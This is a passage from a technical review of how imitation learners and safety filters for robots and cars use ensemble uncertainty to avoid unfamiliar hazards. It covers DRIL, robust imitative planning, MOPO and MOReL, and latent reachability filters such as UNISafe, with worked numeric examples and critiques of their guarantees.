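On the real arm, the precision-weighted method also needed fewer interventions, averaging 10.5 instead of 16.5 for the shaft and 16.0 instead of 20.3 for the ring, so it seems to have requested help at better moments rather than simply more often. In the simulated gaps, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 78% of training runs, hardly more than the doubt rule alone, probably because it had encountered too few collisions to estimate risk well.

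These conditions suited the method. The simulated expert was programmed to slow down in narrow places, and the four people had experience with robots and practised on progressively narrower gaps beforehand. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that a demonstrator in a hurry might move fast even where precision matters, and they suggest learning such differences between people.

The weighting could be harmful when a hazard is new. If somebody leaves a pallet in an open area that the expert always crossed at speed, the speed network may still predict fast movement there. The method would then divide the ensemble's variance by a large number and might not hand control to the expert. In the real shaft task, the arm couldn't have detected a new obstacle, because the policy's only inputs were the positions of the arm and the target part. The method is useful for familiar dangers that require precision,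 but it would need a separate novelty test, like ThriftyDAgger's, to handle unfamiliar ones.

### Guarantees for idealised learners

None of these experiments proves that asking for help prevents accidents in general. Two theoretical papers do give such guarantees, but for learners that nobody can run as written.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learning agent that has a list of possible world models and updates the probability of each from experience. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 0.99. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models. A higher level admits more models and so makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also defer to a mentor, who may be a person.

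Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause events that have never happened before. The designers don't need to specify which events to avoid. Roughly, this works because past data can't distinguish a model in which a new event is harmless from one in which it ends all reward. If the second model has enough probability for the agent to keep considering it, the agent avoids the event.

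The proofs assume that the list of models includes the true one. The result about new events also requires the list to include suitable models that predict disaster, with enough initial probability. An ordinary ensemble is not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following. The learner considers the policies that remain plausible given the demonstrator's past actions. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator. For example, if one plausible policy turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each, the learner turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3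 and asks with probability 0.2. It would never ask if the policies agreed completely, and it would always ask if one always turned left and the other always turned right.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner considers, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to bound the probability, with the learner in control, of an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control. They also show that requests for help become rare. Unlike the theory behind DAgger, theirs doesn't need an environment that restarts after a mistake. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so it offers no protection if the demonstrator would probably have hit the new obstacle too.

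Running either learner requires a list that contains the true world or the demonstrator's true policy. Including every computable possibility is the obvious way to ensure this, but then nobody can compute the probabilities exactly. A shorter list may make the calculation feasible, but it may also omit the truth, in which case the proofs no longer apply. The reinforcement learner would also have to find the best policy against the worst of its models, a very hard planning problem even for a short list. An ensemble of five or ten networks can be seen as a rough approximation to such a list, but its members are all fitted to the same data, and probably none of them is exactly right.

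## 2019–2020: Imitation learners that choose cautious actions themselves

In 2019 and 2020, a few groups used similar uncertainty estimates to make imitation learners cautious even without an expert to ask for help. Some used the estimate only during training, to teach the policy to stay in situations the demonstrations covered. Others used it to choose among several plans while the robot was acting. This makes their work the closest counterpart in imitation learning to the collision predictors of 2017 and 2018.

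### Driving learned from traffic cameras

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a driving policy entirely from 45 minutes of recorded traffic. Cameras on a tall building above Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area captured the paths of 5,596 cars. Training also used a hand-written penalty for coming close to other cars or overlapping lane markings, so this isn't pure imitation. But the policy couldn't try anything out during training, so, like a cloned policy, it had to learn from what drivers happened to do.

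Training has three steps:

1. A world model learns to predict the traffic around a car one moment ahead. Its inputs are the last 20 states, the car's acceleration and steering, and some random numbers that stand for whatever the other drivers might do.
2. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks another action, and so on for T steps.
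3. The algorithm adds up the costs of the predicted states and adjusts the policy to reduce the total. The world model stays fixed.

The total cost is

sum over the T predicted states of [C(state) + λ · U(state)]

where C is the traffic cost, U is the world model's uncertainty about the state, and λ is 0.5. To compute U, the researchers run the model several times with dropout on and add up the variances of all its outputs. The action and the random numbers are the same in every run, so the predictions differ because of dropout and not because traffic is unpredictable. U is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

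They also subtract the average uncertainty on the training data, divide by its standard deviation, and set negative results to zero. If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a predicted state with an uncertainty of 1.8 has a U of 0, while one with 3.0 has a U of 2. The policy is therefore penalized only for states with above-average uncertainty, and isn't rewarded for seeking out the most ordinary traffic.

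Without this penalty, the policy learned to exploit the world model's errors. Its predicted traffic cost was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for a policy trained with the penalty, but the model's uncertainty was 1,081 instead of 0.4. In tests, the policy without the penalty never reached the end of the road. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would soon visit the states that its model wrongly predicted to be good, and the new data would correct the model. A fixed set of recordings can't provide that correction, which is also why uncertainty penalties became common in offline reinforcement learning.

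In the test, a policy succeeded if its car reached the end of the road section without hitting another car or leaving the road:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty, world model with random numbers | 74.8% |
| Uncertainty penalty, world model without them | 69.1% |
| Imitation over several steps, world model without random numbers | 63.7% |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% |
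| Behavioural cloning | 7.3% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 0% |

The other cars replayed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car under test, so some of these crashes would probably not happen on a real road. The comparison between policies is still informative because they all faced the same traffic.

"Imitation over several steps" is a variant that Henaff and colleagues call *expert regularisation*. It replaces both the traffic cost and the uncertainty penalty with the distance between each predicted state and the state that the human driver actually reached at that moment:

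sum over the T predicted states of ‖predicted state − recorded state‖

This variant compares whole stretches of driving rather than single actions, as cloning does, so it also penalises small errors that later lead far from the recording. It raised the success rate from 7.3% to 63.7% without measuring uncertainty. Much of the improvement over cloning may therefore have come from training over several steps. Both methods did much better when trained on longer predicted sequences.

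The variant is less robust in another way, as its success rate was only 4.6% when the world model included the random numbers. These come from a network that takes the recorded future as input, and they may have contained so much information about that future that the model hardly responded to the policy's actions. Imitation over several steps also needs recordings of good drivers, whereas the uncertainty penalty can in principle work with recordings of any driver.

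Henaff and colleagues use the uncertainty estimate only in training. After training, the policy network runs without it and cannot measure how unfamiliar its surroundings are. The network has learned actions that tend to keep it in familiar traffic, which helps limit compounding errors, but it would not take special care if an object suddenly appeared in its lane. The test cars came from the same recordings as the training cars, so the experiment contained no novel hazards.

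### Disagreement as a reward

Henaff took part in a second project that needs no world model and no hand-written cost. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, let the learner practise in its environment and reward it for staying where several cloned policies agree. Their method, DRIL, works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of policies by behavioural cloning, each on its own resample of the demonstrations.
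2. Measure how much the ensemble disagrees about the expert's own actions, and set a threshold near the top of that range.
3. Let the learner act. Each action earns +1 if the ensemble's disagreement about it is at or below the threshold, and −1 otherwise.
4. Alternate between a reinforcement learning update on these rewards and a cloning update on the demonstrations.

When actions are discrete, disagreement is the variance of the probabilities that the policies assign to the chosen action. If five policies assign an action probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the variance is 0.001. If they assign another action 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.01, the learner would earn +1 for the first action and −1 for the second.

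The learner uses the cloning updates to learn what to do in familiar states, and the reward to learn to return to them after a mistake. Unlike in DAgger, the expert doesn't have to answer questions, but the learner has to make mistakes during training, which is a problem on a real road.

Brantley and colleagues prove that the learner's expected extra cost over T steps is at most 3uκεT. Here ε measures how far training falls short of the best possible result, and *u* is the same limit on the cost of one wrong action as in the bound for DAgger. The new quantity, κ, depends on the task and the ensemble. To compute it, divide the states into a set S and the rest:

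- α is the largest ratio, for any state in S, between how often some policy could visit the state and how often the expert visits it.
- β is the smallest variance of the ensemble for any state outside S and any action.
- κ is the lowest value of α/β over all choices of S.

"Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning" (DRIL) calculates its bound for a small problem with three states, one of which the expert never visits. In that state, each policy's probability for a given action could be anything between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. If S contains the other two states, α is at most 1, so κ is at most 12 and the bound is 36*u*εT. The bound for behavior cloning is T²ε. For the same ε, DRIL's bound is lower only if the task is longer than 36*u* steps.

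DRIL did better in simulation than the bound suggests. In 500 trials on this problem, with tasks of up to 500 steps, cloning did well on average but very badly in some trials. DRIL's extra cost was low in every trial and hardly increased with task length, even with a single demonstration.

Because of how κ is defined, a single silent failure is enough to make the bound meaningless. Suppose the learner can reach a state that the expert never visits, and all the cloned policies agree there. If S includes this state, α is infinite, and if S leaves it out, β is zero, so κ is infinite either way.

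In six Atari games, Brantley and colleagues gave the learner 1 to 20 demonstrations. DRIL beat cloning in most cases, often by a lot, and matched the expert in many. They noted alongside their code that a normalisation bug had weakened the expert trajectories, which may have made the expert easier to match.

### When the reward carries little information

Later studies found that the disagreement reward is fragile. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tested it without the alternating cloning updates, and with dropout in place of an ensemble. They used four simulated walking and running robots and trained each method five times:

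| Robot | Behavioural cloning | DRIL's reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 629 | 414 |
| HalfCheetah | 509 | −1,416 |
| Hopper | 1,006 | 762 |
| Walker2D | 220 | 591 |

The disagreement reward alone did worse than cloning on three of the four robots. Two other imitation methods also scored around −1,400 on HalfCheetah, so that failure wasn't specific to the disagreement reward. Still, there is good reason to expect the reward alone to do badly, because it is the same for every familiar action in every familiar state, so a robot can collect it without making any progress. Brantley and colleagues had warned that the cloning updates are essential to their theory and prevent certain failures.

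In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) kept the cloning updates and found a different problem. Their learner had to drive a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks, using only camera images. It output continuous values between −1 and 1 for steering and for throttle or brake.

They compared two ways of producing these values. A *Gaussian policy* draws them from a bell curve, which has no limits, so the program has to cut off anything beyond −1 or 1. A *Beta policy* draws only valid values because the Beta distribution has fixed limits. The ensemble that provided the reward always consisted of five Gaussian policies.

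With a Beta learner, the ensemble's disagreement rarely crossed the threshold, even when the car was driving badly or had left the track, so the reward stayed at +1 most of the time. A constant reward doesn't help a learner distinguish good actions from bad ones, but the reinforcement learning updates kept changing the policy, and it drifted away from the cloned policy it started from.

The formula for disagreement may be part of the reason. For continuous actions, Petrazzini and Antonelo multiply the variance of the ensemble's proposals by the square of the learner's action (with an extra term for the way steering and throttle vary together). If the proposals for steering have a variance of 0.09 and the learner steers as sharply as it can, with a value of 1, the disagreement is 0.09. At 0.2 it is 0.0036, and at 0 it is zero, however much the five policies disagree. A car that holds its course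 and speed in a strange place would thus earn +1. Gaussian policies often produce values beyond the limits before the cut-off, which Beta policies can't do. This may be why Gaussian learners crossed the threshold more often.

The table shows the scores when the learner drew its actions at random from its distribution, which usually worked better than taking the average. The experts scored about 900.

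| Demonstrations | Best cloned policy | Best DRIL policy during training | The same DRIL learner at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gaussian expert | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, Gaussian expert | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1, Beta expert | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, Beta expert | 794 | 738 | 267 |

At its best, DRIL helped a good deal with one demonstration and little or not at all with 20. However, the researchers picked the best policy by its score in the game, which an imitation learner normally wouldn't have. By the end of training, DRIL had fallen below the best cloned policy in three of the four cases. Gaussian learners also declined, and neither larger ensembles, wider networks nor changes to the reward prevented the decline. The study trained each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a decline in all eight combinations of learner and data is unlikely to be due to chance.

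### Planning a way back

Brantley and colleagues' learner has to visit unfamiliar states to learn how to leave them. Di Palo and Johns (2020), in *SAFARI*, avoid this by planning the return while the robot is acting. An autoencoder trained on the demonstrations measures how unfamiliar a state is, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. At each step, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a familiar state, and the robot carries out

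cloned action + 0.2 · first action of that sequence

If the predicted states are too unfamiliar, the robot stops. In simulation, looking several steps ahead let it predict failures sooner, with about the same accuracy.

The correction itself made only a small difference. Out of 50 attempts, the robot placed a cube correctly 8.8 times on average with the correction and 7.6 times without it, and it stacked two cubes 5.9 times instead of 3.4. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation across the ten repetitions. Di Palo and Johns tested their method for collecting demonstrations on a real robot, but not the correction. Later work, such as *Get Back Here* (2023), continued the idea of planning a return to the demonstrated states.

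### Scoring plans by what the expert would do

*Robust imitative planning* (RIP) also works while the car is driving, but it compares whole plans instead of correcting a cloned action. Filos, Tigas and colleagues developed it in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) from the method in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018). The earlier method trains one network to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a given trajectory in a given scene. A planner then looks for a trajectory that leads towards the destination and that an expert would be likely to drive.

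A plan *y* is a list of the car's future positions, s₁ to s_T, and *x* is what the car observes. The network estimates the likelihood of the plan one position at a time:

q(y | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · … · p(s_T | s₁, …, s_(T−1), x)

Each factor is a bell curve whose centre and width the network computes from the observation and the earlier positions. Although each curve has a single peak, their product can represent several options, such as turning left or right, because the later curves depend on the earlier positions. Training maximizes the likelihood of the expert's trajectories.

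RIP trains an ensemble of these networks. Each network gives every plan a log-likelihood. The planner combines a plan's log-likelihoods into one score and adds a term for how close the plan ends to the goal. A conventional controller then turns the chosen positions into steering, throttle and braking. Filos and colleagues assume that the car knows its exact position and that a navigation system supplies the goals.

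Kahn and colleagues' networks predicted collisions and needed examples of them for training. RIP needs only demonstrations, because it uses the expert's behavior as its guide to what is safe. But it does not estimate danger separately, so a low likelihood means only that the expert would probably have done something else.

### The worst case or the average

Filos and colleagues propose two ways of combining the networks' scores. *Worst-case planning* takes the lowest log-likelihood that any network gives each plan and picks the plan for which this value is highest. *Average planning* picks the plan with the highest mean log-likelihood. Separately, they use the variance of the log-likelihoods to detect unfamiliar scenes.

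Here is a made-up example with three networks and three plans that end equally close to the goal:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6 | 12.7 |
| B | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 | 0.2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −7 | −7 | −3 | 8 |

A planner with only network 1 would rate A and C equally and might choose A. The other two networks give A a likelihood roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times lower than network 1 does, since a difference of 7 or 8 in the logarithm is a factor of e⁷ or e⁸. Worst-case planning picks B, which no network rates highly but none rates as very unlikely. Average planning picks C, because its two good scores just outweigh its bad one.

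Average planning is still fairly cautious, because it takes the mean of the logarithms, and a very low likelihood has a very negative logarithm. If the planner averaged the likelihoods themselves, A would score 0.12 and B 0.04, because the high likelihood network 1 gives A would outweigh the other two. With the logarithms, B scores far better than A. A very low likelihood from one network can therefore rule out a plan under either rule, although worst-case planning is more cautious.

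RIP plans by starting with a trajectory and improving it step by step, using the gradient of the score. A variant that instead chose from a fixed set of 64 trajectories based on the expert's driving was 20 times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes. It did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, probably because a new road may need a path that nobody drove in training.

### Roads unlike those in training

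To test RIP, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All the methods learned from demonstrations by CARLA's own rule-based autopilot in one town. They then had to drive in places with features absent from that town, including hills, roundabouts and turns that aren't right angles. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The table gives success rates with their standard errors:

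| Method | Abnormal turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with route commands | 66% ± 7 | 60% ± 29 | 20% ± 0 | 5% ± 6 |
| Single density model | 74% ± 11 | 70% ± 11 | 20% ± 9 | 47% ± 15 |
| Ensemble, best case | 69% ± 9 | 75% ± 0 | 6% ± 10 | 51% ± 21 |
| Ensemble, average | 84% ± 14 | 97.5% ± 8 | 38% ± 6 | 65% ± 23 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% ± 14 | 87.5% ± 13 | 42% ± 6 | 63% ± 5 |

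Average and worst-case planning beat the single model in all four settings, but the estimates are imprecise. On abnormal turns, worst-case planning was 13 percentage points ahead of the single model, with standard errors of 14 and 11 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for roundabouts, where worst-case planning was 22 points ahead, and for hills, where average planning was 27.5 points ahead. Even so, the best method failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

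The best-case row shows a control method that also uses an ensemble but gives each plan its highest score from any network. This method did about as well as the single model on turns, hills and the busy town, and worse on roundabouts. Training several networks was therefore not enough, and the planner also had to give weight to the low scores.

However, average planning beat worst-case planning by 10 points on hills, so pessimism alone doesn't explain the gain. Averaging also cancels mistakes that the networks make independently, as it did for the gridworld agents in Kenton and colleagues' lava experiment. Worst-case planning still had fewer violations and accidents per kilometre than the single model in all four settings, and fewer than average planning in every setting except hills.

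Planning itself may also help, since even the single density model did better than cloning in three of the four settings. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) compared a planner with a directly trained policy on a simulated navigation task with only four demonstrations. When the starting area grew from a square 1 metre across to one 40 metres across, the planner succeeded from significantly more of the new positions than the policy did, although it planned at most 3 metres ahead.

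Filos and colleagues also tested RIP on recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore by having it predict the path a vehicle took. In Boston, the average error fell from 3.64 metres with the single model to 3.39 with average planning and 3.29 with worst-case planning. These results are only weak evidence about avoiding hazards, because the recordings were new to the networks but not necessarily unusual, and no car had to drive the predicted path.

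Few later papers seem to report results on CARNOVEL. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses it to compare another planner with RIP and the single density model. Without more such tests, the evidence for RIP comes largely from the original experiments, which used one simulator and a few dozen runs per setting.

### Four seconds before the crash

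Filos and colleagues also tested whether the variance could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before impact, an interval based on research into drivers' reaction times. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's uncertainty, measured as the negative log-likelihood of its plan, didn't work as a warning at all.

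Four seconds is far more notice than some other imitation learners had. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 40 metres in that time. In Lee and colleagues' test with the unfamiliar obstacle, uncertainty rose late enough to worry them, but the policy they tested evaluated only the next action. RIP evaluates a plan several seconds long, so its networks can disagree about a later part of the road before the car gets there.

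Since the scenes came from each method's own crashes, the result also shows the limits of RIP's planning. The networks already disagreed four seconds before the crash, but the planner, which accounts for disagreement, still didn't find a safe plan. If all the available plans score badly, worst-case planning picks the least bad one and the car keeps driving. Neither rule makes the car stop when even the best plan scores poorly.

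*Adaptive robust imitative planning* (AdaRIP) adds a call to the expert for such cases. If the variance of the chosen plan is above a threshold, the expert takes over driving. AdaRIP then trains the networks further on the expert's demonstration, so that similar roads become more familiar. The researchers set the threshold on separate data to keep the share of dangerous scenes the system misses at a chosen level.

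On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose as the autopilot supplied more demonstrations. AdaRIP is similar to DAgger, but the car first tries to handle an unfamiliar road and calls the expert only when the disagreement about its best plan is too high. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and that networks trained this way tend to forget earlier learning. The threshold also depends on examples of dangerous scenes, so it may not suit other kinds of hazard.

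### New roads but familiar obstacles

CARNOVEL tests new road layouts, not new obstacles. The car gets into trouble at a roundabout because its policy hasn't learned to drive around one, not because the roundabout itself is dangerous. Most of the things it can hit are of kinds it met in training. The benchmark therefore shows that an imitation learner can use uncertainty to choose better actions in unfamiliar places, but not that it can steer around a novel hazard.

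An obstacle could be harder for RIP than a roundabout, because the likelihood of a plan depends on the plan as well as on the scene. If a pallet lies on a straight road where the expert always stayed in its lane, the networks may disagree about driving straight on, with log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −6. But they may well all give −8 to swerving across the lane marking, because the expert never did that. Under both planning rules, the car would then drive straight into the pallet, even though the variance for that plan, about 4.7, is high enough that AdaRIP might call the expert.

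The planner could do better if the demonstrations included similar manoeuvres, such as stopping behind a queue or passing a parked car. A plan to brake might then score −4 with every network, and worst-case planning would choose it over driving straight on, whose lowest score is −6. Average planning would still drive straight on into the pallet, because that plan's mean score is −3, compared with −4 for braking.

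## 2020–2026: Keeping policies where a learned world model can predict

RIP could drive into the pallet because its networks estimate what an expert would do, not what happens when a car hits something. A world model predicts the results of an action, but its predictions are reliable only near its training data. From 2020, several groups built methods that keep a robot where its world model can predict well. The first methods were for reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, and by 2025 there were safety filters that work with any policy, including a cloned one.

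### Penalising uncertain predictions or ending the run

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. If it trains the policy inside a world model, the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, as Henaff and colleagues' driving policy did when trained without an uncertainty penalty. The standard methods for addressing this problem come from two 2020 papers.

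*MOPO* (2020) (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization) subtracts a penalty from the reward at every predicted step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r is the reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the world model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*MOReL* (2020) (Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning) sorts every combination of state and action into known and unknown. An unknown one ends the predicted run in a special state called HALT:

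- if U(s, a) > threshold, the next state is HALT and the reward is −κ
- otherwise, the next state and the reward are the usual ones

In practice, U is the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions of the next state, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10 and a well-recorded route earns 5. Three networks predict that the shortcut will take the robot to positions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.9 respectively, so their largest disagreement is 0.9. If MOPO uses 0.9 as its uncertainty estimate u, with a penalty weight of λ = 2, the shortcut scores 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 and the policy takes it. With a disagreement threshold of 0.5, MOReL ends the run at the shortcut, so the policy learns to use the recorded route. Under MOPO, a large enough reward can outweigh any given amount of uncertainty.

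*MOPO* includes a proof that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this error without knowing the real environment. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original experiments set u to the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicted. This is an aleatoric estimate rather than a measure of disagreement between the networks. Kahn and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a variance learned in this way does not necessarily rise on unfamiliar inputs.

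The penalty can also limit a policy's performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. Penalties of this type are still used, however. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses one based on epistemic uncertainty to train policies for real robots.

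### Imitation with a second dataset

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang et al., 2021) applied the idea to imitation learning. Its method, MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data), uses a few examples of the expert's actions and a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state). The transitions can come from a much weaker policy and need no rewards.

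MILO learns a world model from a second dataset of transitions, collected by a policy weaker than the expert. Because the weaker policy makes more mistakes, this dataset can include what happens after a mistake. MILO then trains a new policy inside the model to visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert, with a penalty where the model is uncertain.

The extra data has to cover the states and actions on the expert's path, but not everything the robot could do. For a warehouse robot, recordings of clumsy driving along the expert's routes might be enough. In simulated control tasks, Chang and colleagues collected the extra data with policies that scored less than half as much as the expert. MILO imitated the expert successfully from very few examples, while behavioural cloning failed completely.

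MILO therefore addresses compounding error more than novel hazards. If neither dataset contains a pallet, the world model can't predict what hitting one would do. MOPO, MOReL and MILO all use the uncertainty estimate only during training, as Henaff and colleagues did.

### Finding the point of no return

A *latent safety filter* does run while the robot is acting and, like the blocking classifier in Kenton and colleagues' gridworld, can replace the policy's actions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, designed one for failures that are hard to describe with a formula, such as a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. The filter has four parts:

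1. An *encoder* compresses the camera images into a latent state z. A world model predicts the next latent state for any action.
2. A *failure classifier* gives each latent state a number ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible and positive otherwise. It learns this from images that people have labelled.
3. A *safety value* V(z) is negative if the robot can no longer avoid a failure.
4. An *override rule* computes the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to. If this value is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the action that a separate safety policy considers safest.

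The classifier isn't enough by itself, because it reacts only once the sweets are on the table. If the arm yanks the bag up by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, identifies such states in advance:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach}

Here z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose the bag is lying still, with ℓ = 0.8. Lifting it gently leads to a state with value 0.5, and yanking it leads to one with value −0.4. The bag's current value is min{0.8, 0.5} = 0.5, so the robot can still keep the sweets in. Just after a yank, nothing has spilled yet and ℓ might still be 0.7, but every action leads to a value of −0.4 or less, so V is −0.4 and the filter would have blocked the yank.

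Calculating V exactly isn't feasible for latent states made up of hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. The approximation gave an early warning in one simulated example, where an arm reached for a green block between two red ones and the red blocks fell over. V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier's output turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

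In 50 runs of this task, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling red blocks still toppled them 36% of the time. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in all the other runs. An alternative filter, based on the estimated risk of failure, reduced the rate to 28%. A stricter threshold lowered it to 22%, but then the arm did not finish 70% of the runs.

The filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter with a red bag of Skittles and then replayed an unsafe movement with other bags. It prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a new background, but not with two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. They suggest that the encoder encoded similar-looking bags similarly, while the world model had no data on how the stiffer ones would move. The filter had no uncertainty estimate that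 might have caught this silent failure.

### Safe futures that exist only in the model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) added an estimate of the world model's uncertainty to a safety filter. The resulting filter, UNISafe, is the most direct attempt so far to make a robot avoid failures that its training data doesn't contain.

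They demonstrate the problem with a simulated car viewed from above. The car must stay out of a purple rectangle, and the training data lacks examples of it driving in. When the world model predicted the result of driving into the rectangle, its images showed the car jumping to a safe spot. The model had learned to produce images like those in its data, so it replaced the unfamiliar situation with a familiar one.

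A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the rectangle as safe. The formula for V makes this worse because it uses the best available action, so a single overoptimistic prediction can give a dangerous state a high value.

Seo and colleagues measure how uncertain the world model is about the transition, given the current state and the action. Checking whether the predicted state is unfamiliar would miss the error, because the wrongly predicted state looks normal.

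They do this with an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for robot arms, trained separately from the world model. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and a width. The width represents aleatoric uncertainty. The *ensemble divergence* removes this part:

u = H(average of the networks' bell curves) − average of H(each bell curve)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same curve, the two terms are equal and u is zero, however wide the curve is. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average curve is much more spread out than any single one, and u is large.

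Suppose two networks each predict a distribution over a single number, and their means are 4 apart. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, they hardly overlap and u is about 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If both have a standard deviation of 4, they overlap a lot and u is only about 0.12. The variance of the two means is 4 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish a real disagreement from a small difference between two vague predictions.

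### Counting uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe replaces the classifier's output ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest uncertainty that counts as familiar and κ is a positive scaling factor. Take a state that the classifier rates as safe, with ℓ = 0.6, and let ε = 1 and κ = 1. If the step into this state has an uncertainty of 0.7, the result is min{0.6, 0.3} = 0.3, and the state still counts as safe. If the uncertainty is 1.4, the result is min{0.6, −0.4} = −0.4. The state now counts as a failure, and the filter refuses any action that leads to it.

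Unlike the penalty in MOPO, this can't be outweighed by a reward, because the filter doesn't use rewards. The new number is also used to calculate V, so the filter looks several steps ahead. It blocks an action if the robot could not avoid an uncertain step afterwards, and the safety policy learns to steer back towards familiar states. The collision predictors of 2017 and 2018 also used uncertainty to choose among actions, but only over a short planned sequence.

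Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for human help when even the safety policy's action is too uncertain. In a demonstration, a block of a new colour didn't make the robot stop, but larger changes to the scene did.

### What the conformal threshold guarantees

The choice of ε matters a great deal, and Seo and colleagues make it with *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from held-out data. For the simulated block task described below, the procedure was:

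1. Set aside 100 recorded trajectories that none of the networks has trained on.
2. For each one, find the level that only 5% of its uncertainty values exceed.
3. Sort the 100 levels and use the 96th smallest as ε.

A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95% probability of exceeding ε on no more than 5% of its steps. This bounds false alarms in familiar situations. Failure detectors for imitation policies use similar thresholds.

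The bound doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect a novel hazard. The procedure uses only familiar trajectories, so it can't show how high the uncertainty will be elsewhere. A detector that ignored the robot's surroundings and output random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee but miss about 95% of hazards. Whether u rises near a novel hazard depends on the ensemble, and only tests can show that it does.

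Seo and colleagues also say that steps above ε can be reliably classified as unfamiliar, because familiar steps rarely exceed it. This doesn't quite follow, because when unfamiliar steps are rare, most of the steps above ε can still be familiar. If a robot takes 10,000 familiar steps and 50 unfamiliar ones, a false alarm rate of 5% produces 500 false alarms, so about nine out of ten alarms would be false even if all 50 unfamiliar steps were detected.

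The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal (2026) use a similar threshold in *When World Models Lie* and point out that a filter's interventions can break this assumption if the held-out data contains none.

### A car with no failures in its data

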